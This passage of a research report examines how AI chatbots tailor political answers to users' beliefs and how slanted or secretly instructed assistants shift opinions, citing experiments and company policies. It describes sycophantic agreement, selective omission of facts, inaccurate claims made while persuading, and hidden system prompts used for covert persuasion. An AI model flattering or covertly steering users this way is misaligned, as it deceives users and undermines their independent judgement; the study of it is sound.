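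Memory can carry political views into unrelated subjects. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT, again running GPT-4o, four opinions typical of a Republican or a Democratic voter, on guns, abortion, DEI and vaccination. They stored the opinions in custom instructions in one version and in memory in another, and never mentioned a party. They asked eight questions on other subjects. The "Republican" answers used the words "economy" and "local" more, and the "Democratic" ones used "democracy" and "global" more. The results were similar for custom instructions and memory. An account with no stored opinions got answers most similar to those of the Democrat with custom instructions. Eight questions are enough to show a pattern in wording but too few to measure how large or common it is.

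The effect also appears outside the United States. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research news service, reports that researchers tested 21 models with a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user of unknown politics, and that all 21 models altered their answers to some degree. Fortune reports that statements such as "I am a Democrat" also swayed models to varying degrees in the study of 16 million answers about the 2024 US election.

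A Financial Times analysis found that every major chatbot nudges its users towards more moderate views, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Grok nudges them towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. This can be true even if assistants fit their answers to users' political beliefs. An assistant that gives a far-right user a centre-right answer and a far-left user a centre-left one nudges both towards moderate views while telling them different things.

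### A tailoring score

These studies all use different scales, which makes it hard to say which assistant tailors its answers most. A simple score would help. Researchers could ask the same question from the accounts of two kinds of user and measure the average difference in slant between the answers. They would then subtract the average difference between repeated answers to the same user, because models' answers vary from one attempt to the next.

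Suppose a tester asks each question twice from each account and scores each answer from −1 (gives only the left's case) to +1 (gives only the right's case).

| Question | Answers to the liberal | Answers to the conservative | Difference between users | Difference between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −0.8, −0.6 | +0.6, +0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Gun control | −0.7, −0.5 | +0.5, +0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
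| Taxes | −0.6, −0.4 | +0.4, +0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | −0.6 | +0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The tailoring score is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, out of a maximum of 2. The average slant of all twelve answers is zero, though none of them is balanced. If the assistant answers fairly when it knows nothing about the user, a tester with a blank account will find neither slant nor one-sided answers, and will report that the assistant is neutral.

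The subtraction keeps random variation in an assistant's answers from raising its score. If the answers differ by 0.9 on average regardless of who asks, the difference between users and the difference between repeats are both 0.9, so the score is zero.

The score doesn't show direction, so a tester also has to check whether each user's answers move towards that user's side. Kimi K2.5, for example, would get a high score for its reaction to stated opinions even though it moved away from them. Realistic accounts are harder to set up than blank ones, as the trouble with ChatGPT's memory showed, and two or three characters can't represent everyone. But the method needs no access to the model, so journalists and regulators could use it. A federal agency that tests a supplier's model with a fixed list of questions and no user profile would miss tailoring.

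### Adapting the answer without changing the facts

A high score doesn't always mean something is wrong. If a user asks for the conservative case against a carbon tax, the assistant should write it. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

Suppose a conservative farmer and a progressive student each ask whether a carbon tax is a good idea. The assistant could reasonably discuss diesel and fertiliser with the farmer and heating bills with the student. It could also use plainer or more technical language, or answer in Spanish. It can do all this without changing what either of them learns about the policy.

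It would be different if the assistant told only the student that such taxes tend to reduce emissions, and only the farmer that they can hit poorer households hardest. Both statements are defensible, but each user would miss the fact their own side most needs to hear. Likewise, if the evidence makes an assistant 95% sure of something, it should be 95% sure whoever is asking.

The hard cases involve relevance, because a short answer has to leave things out and the farmer does have more use for a paragraph on diesel. One workable check is to swap the two answers. The assistant has adapted acceptably if the farmer could read the student's answer and find different examples, but no important fact or doubt that the farmer's own answer left out. By this check, the different restaurant tips are harmless, the separate lists of news sources are questionable, and the omissions that Fu and colleagues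 counted are a fault.

### For and against personalised political answers

People tend to listen to someone who understands their concerns. A conservative lectured in progressive vocabulary may stop reading before reaching the evidence, and an assistant that begins with what the reader cares about may convey more of that evidence. Doctors and teachers routinely adapt in this way.

Personalisation could also correct a default that doesn't suit everyone. Most assistants' usual answers lean left, so they are further from a conservative's views than from a liberal's. Many people would also say they should be free to choose their assistant's outlook, as they choose their newspaper, and that a company that refuses to let them is imposing its own.

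The last argument is a good reason to let people choose, but it doesn't justify guessing their beliefs. Hall describes a user whose history shows a passion for trans inclusion and who asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. An assistant that personalises its answer without saying so will give the best case against restrictions and may leave out that several European countries have tightened their rules. The user finds the answer convincing and doesn't know that someone else got a different one.

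Knowing that an assistant tailors its answers may not fully solve the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical economics paper, models an adviser that cares about both accuracy and how the listener feels. Listeners who don't understand this mistake the flattery for information. Those who do can discount it, but they still learn less because the adviser's message depends less on the facts.

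Tailored answers are also hard to criticise in public, because only the user who gets an answer sees it. By contrast, when a newspaper prints something false, its critics can all read the same page.

Hall proposes that users declare a viewpoint instead of having the assistant guess it. In a prototype, the assistant first gives a neutral answer and then offers versions from named perspectives, such as libertarian or MAGA. Other designs would show two perspectives side by side or let political groups supply their own. Letting users choose seems clearly better than guessing, and it fits people's stated preference for neutral answers. But Hall concedes that few users might read the extra versions, and that those who pick a perspective in advance could put themselves in an echo chamber.

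The federal neutrality rule allows partisan judgements that the user prompts or can readily see, and Hall reads this as encouraging companies to infer what users want. A labelled menu would clearly qualify, but it is much less clear that someone who once mentioned opposing abortion has "prompted" a conservative answer about taxes.

### Sending chosen messages to chosen groups

To send different political messages to different groups on purpose, a company would need to know users' politics, give the model a separate instruction for each group, and find out which messages worked.

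Companies already have much of the information that could reveal a user's political beliefs. The chatbots in the study by Jain and colleagues had only two weeks of mostly unpolitical conversation to draw on. The researchers point out that Gemini can use a person's web searches and that the Meta AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram, which would reveal far more.

Fitting a chatbot's answers to a user's politics is technically easy. PsyPost describes an experiment in which researchers secretly added a line such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything participants typed, and didn't tell them that the chatbot might be biased. The researchers assigned the hidden lines at random, but with very little extra software a company could assign them based on each user's inferred politics.

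Learning which messages change users' opinions is harder. Technology companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users and compare clicks or time spent, but these don't measure changes of opinion. For that, companies would have to survey users or look for actions such as donating or signing a petition.

A government has less of this than a company does. It could order or pay a company to do the work, or build its own chatbot and collect data on the people who use it. In the United States, the Privacy Act generally forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions, including one for law enforcement. A government could also write a hidden system prompt for an assistant that runs on someone else's model, as an ordinary business customer can.

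The best-documented cases of deliberate slant are cruder than tailoring answers to users' politics. Musk's company changed Grok's instructions, Gab told Arya which positions to take, and Truth Search drew on a short list of conservative outlets, but none of these cases shows a company giving different messages to different groups. The audiences of Gab and Truth Social had largely sorted themselves by politics, so the owners had little need to sort them.

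This kind of targeting would be harder to detect than ordinary sycophancy. If every user gets the same conclusion, supported by whichever argument suits them, the answers all have the same slant and the tailoring score is zero. A tester would have to compare the answers' facts and arguments as well as the side they favour. Even then, a difference between two accounts would not show whether somebody had ordered it. Establishing that would require the instructions themselves or an employee willing to describe them.

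### Company rules

Companies' rules on political targeting mainly apply to their customers. Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 but kept a ban on targeting voters. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid people to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying. A campaign that used ChatGPT to write a different message for each group of voters would break these rules. The policies do not cover what OpenAI might do with its own users.

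Users depend on AI companies' promises not to fit answers to their political beliefs. OpenAI's Model Spec allows ChatGPT to adapt its tone without being asked, but not its objectivity. If the company always followed this rule, it would rule out both unintended drift towards a user's views and deliberate targeting. Users can also read and delete ChatGPT's saved memories or turn the feature off. This gives them some control over the information ChatGPT has about them, but it doesn't show them which memory influenced an answer.

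Advertising gives companies a new reason to study their users. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as politics. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would stay free of advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see, but it promised not to use conversations about political views for advertising. That promise does not cover whether those conversations affect the assistant's later answers about politics.

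European law is stricter in principle. It treats political opinions as sensitive data, which companies generally need a person's explicit consent to use. Since October 2025 it has also banned using such data to target political advertisements online. The ban was written for paid messages, so it may not cover an assistant's ordinary answer about taxes or borders.

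## What slanted and tailored answers do to people's views

An assistant's political slant can affect people only if politics comes up in their conversations with it. In October 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults and found that about half use chatbots for something, but only 8%, or about 20 million people, were using them for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). These users mainly wanted to learn about candidates or check facts.

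Usage data count conversations instead of people. The figures below come from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* and Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (both 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Mainly about politics or public records | about 0.5% |
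| One week in September | Touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| One week in September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| One week in September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | about 10% |
| Election Day | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

The spring figure is probably so much lower than September's 5.75% because Free Systems counted only conversations whose main topic was politics. People use Claude heavily for work and study, so the shares for ChatGPT or Grok may differ.

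Anthropic reports that few people ask Claude to decide how they should vote, but that they do so much more often in low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. People also turn to chatbots for help with long ballots. The New Republic describes a Californian who uploaded a ballot with 61 candidates for governor, which Claude helped him narrow down to two. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have recommended candidates and made mistakes about voting itself.

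### A slant that users don't know about

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment PsyPost described, in which researchers secretly added partisan instructions to a chatbot. They gave 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services, discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it.

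Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those of people who used the neutral version. In the other task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Their opinions again tended to move towards the chatbot's slant, though not in every group.

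The partisan versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but framed the budget differently, with the conservative version emphasising security and the liberal one fairness. However, the slant was cruder than that of any mainstream assistant, no real money was at stake, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversations.

An assistant's ordinary answers can also change people's views. On subjects that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, the neutral version shifted members of both parties to the left, and the liberal version shifted them no further.

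Slanted writing help can have a similar effect. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. An assistant that suggested sentences favouring one side influenced both the posts and the opinions people gave afterwards. Fisher and colleagues note that other studies of autocomplete found no such influence.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

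In most of the larger experiments, researchers tell a chatbot to argue for a position and then measure how far people's views move. The main ones are reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did the same with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

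| Experiment | People | Comparison | Immediate effect | Share left after a month or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 British issues | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points of agreement, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 36–42%, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, elections in the US, Canada and Poland | about 6,000 | A chatbot arguing for the other candidate | 2–3 points more people choosing the chatbot's candidate in the US, 6–10 in Canada and Poland | about a third |
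| Chen and colleagues, first study, two US issues | 12,988 | An unrelated video or a blank page | 20 points more people agreeing on immigration, 14 on the minimum wage | no figure |

The last figure for Lin and colleagues comes from a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. A person can move nine points on a scale without changing sides, so the effects are not directly comparable. The effect was probably smaller in the US presidential race because Americans already knew the candidates well, especially Donald Trump.

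These effects are large by the standards of political campaigning. In the immigration test, a short video by a human advocate raised agreement by 13.5 points, while the chatbots raised it by 20. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 56 elite debaters to research their subjects and compete with AI for bonuses. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's writing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

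### People who disagree

Slanted answers persuade even people who disagree with them. In the British experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who opposed the chatbot's position. In the contest with humans, 48% of opponents who talked to AI ended up supporting its side, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The effect is larger among opponents partly because someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

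Conversations with chatbots can also mobilise supporters. Lin and colleagues found that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting about two points higher than those who talked to a pro-Harris one. Harris supporters likewise gave higher ratings after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. These were stated intentions, and the effect did not appear consistently in Canada or Poland.

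### Fitting the argument to the person

Fitting an argument to the listener makes it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's opinion and reasons, and also trained models on personal details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a small advantage for advertisements matched to a reader's personality. In Poland, personalisation made no significant difference to vote choice, but it increased the chatbot's effect on the likelihood of voting among one candidate's supporters, though not the other's.

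An official trying to win support for a border law would therefore probably gain little by giving each listener a different argument instead of using one good argument for everybody. The experiments used only a short profile, and an assistant with years of someone's conversations might do better. Personalisation could also matter by making people more willing to talk to the assistant at all, an effect these experiments can't detect.

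### Persuasion and accuracy

Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade did. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points when it could use facts but by only 2.5 when it had to avoid them. But Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to use facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

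The extra claims were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. About 30% of claims were inaccurate under the combination of settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, compared with 16% on average. In the election experiments, the models were told to be truthful but still made more inaccurate claims for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones in all three countries.

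But the errors do not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces more claims may run out of accurate ones. So a company could probably make an assistant persuasive without having it lie, and checking individual claims would not catch an assistant that persuades by leaving out true facts, as the invented Lark and Raven did.

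### Answers that confirm a belief

All these experiments measure movement towards a position that the researchers chose. An assistant that tailors its answers to users' beliefs may do harm without moving people, on average, towards any one position. Suppose two neighbours rate their support for a carbon tax at 30 and 70 out of 100. After each consults an assistant that agrees with them, their ratings are 20 and 80. Average support is still 50, but the gap has grown from 40 points to 60. They have also learned different facts, so they have less common ground when they next discuss the tax.

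Someone whose assistant contradicts them may at least notice and object. Someone whose assistant agrees with them has little reason to check its answer.

In three experiments published in 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss politics with agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. Short conversations with the agreeable ones made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, mostly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. People also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, partisans who talked to a chatbot from their own side became more opposed to the other side's policies, but no more supportive of their own side's than people who used the neutral version.

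The claim that people come to share fewer facts is less well tested. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which chatbots that shared people's politics left them less informed. Bisbee and colleagues found that Grok recommended very different news sources to left-wing and right-wing users, but those users were simulated, so the study could not measure effects on people's beliefs. A proper test would give real people tailored or untailored assistants for several months and then ask people on both political sides the same factual questions.

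### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People who doubt that chatbots will sway elections point out that most experiments pay participants to have a political conversation they might never have chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuading people outside a survey depends on getting them to keep such conversations going.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this objection in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant that 3,160 registered voters from three states used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participant's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. These assistants could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. Other participants kept an unmodified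 assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| Treatment | Shift on the three-question index | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The hidden effect on the index was barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect on support for the payment was not distinguishable from zero.

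The hidden version had few chances to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added suggested questions and an economic news story to create more openings. The mentions were also weak, since users whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

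A smaller test in the same project was closer to how most people would encounter a slanted answer. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly gave either a positive view of it or a balanced one. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden slant can therefore have a moderate effect when people are discussing the subject, but inserting an argument into conversations about something else has a much smaller effect.

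Sceptics can also argue that people who discuss politics with chatbots tend to be the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. Changing people's minds about basic income should have been easier than changing them about abortion or a presidential race, because few Americans have firm views on basic income.

The study doesn't rule out larger effects from a determined company. The researchers changed only the system prompt and kept the argument restrained, while a company could also choose the model's sources or fine-tune it to persuade. They cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

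### From an experiment to an election

An assistant's effect on an election depends on the size of its effect in one conversation multiplied by the number of people who have that conversation. Suppose a million people vote in an election and a company secretly sets its assistant to favour one candidate.

1. If 8% of voters ask chatbots about the elections, as in Pew's survey, that is 80,000 people.
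2. If half of them use this company's assistant, 40,000 could get slanted answers.
3. If half of those ask about this contest, 20,000 do.
4. If talking to the assistant wins the candidate two votes per 100 people, roughly as in the US part of the study by Lin and colleagues, the candidate gains 400 votes.
5. If a third of the effect lasts until polling day, 133 votes remain.
6. If news, campaigns and other assistants cancel half of that, the final gain is 67 votes.

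The second, third and sixth steps are guesses. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Low value | Gain | High value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5,000 people have the conversation | 17 votes | 250,000 people do | 833 votes |
| Repetition | Further conversations add nothing | 67 votes | They triple the effect | 200 votes |
| Fading | 10% of the effect is left | 20 votes | All of it is left | 200 votes |
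| Rival sources | They cancel 90% | 13 votes | They cancel nothing | 133 votes |

Attention matters most because it has by far the widest plausible range. The high value assumes that half of voters use chatbots, half of those use this company's, and the assistant brings up the contest with all of them. But Velez and colleagues found that the hidden approach had only about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation. If that held here, the 833 votes would shrink to 83, so reaching more people this way would gain the company almost nothing.

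If all four assumptions took their high values, which is very unlikely, the gain would be 15,000 votes, or 1.5% of the total, which could decide a close race. The effect may fade less before people vote than the basic calculation assumes, because the share of conversations about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day than in September.

Slanted answers are more worrying for a little-known ballot measure than for a presidential race, because voters have weaker opinions about the measure and are more likely to ask an assistant how to vote on it. If 250,000 people used the slanted assistant and it moved them by the one percentage point found for basic income, the measure would gain 2,500 votes. Given the field study's margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 4,000 votes to a gain of about 9,000.

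This calculation covers only a slant towards one side. If an assistant confirmed everyone's existing views, the votes would mostly cancel out and the result would be near zero, even if people became much more certain of those views.

### Warning the users

A chatbot can persuade people even when they have been told it will try. Participants in the election experiments knew in advance that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the field study, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased than one that discussed autumn, but it still changed many of their minds. Neither study randomly assigned who was warned, so a warning could still have reduced the effect somewhat.

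Noticing a chatbot's slant doesn't seem to protect people from its influence. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of those who talked to a partisan chatbot recognised that it was biased, and it influenced them about as much as it did the others. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected on some questions. The sample was small, and these people may differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that education helps.

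Two experiments from 2026 are more encouraging. Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a brief lesson about AI gave people some protection against political persuasion, and Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. But when Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested biased writing suggestions on subjects such as the death penalty, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards significantly reduced how far people's opinions shifted. Warnings may work better when a model argues openly than when its slanted words become part of the user's own text.

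These results matter for the FTC's proposal, under which a prominent notice would generally protect a company that gives its assistant a political slant. A notice would let people choose a different assistant, but the slanted one could still influence those who kept using it. A warning that makes people distrust everything a chatbot says about politics will also make them ignore it when it correctly tells them that an election was not stolen.

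The risk of losing users may give companies a stronger reason for restraint. In the field study, people whose assistant secretly argued with them were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they did not use it significantly less during the eight weeks. This risk discourages companies from trying to change users' minds, but not from telling users what they already believe, because people tend to enjoy that and think it fair.
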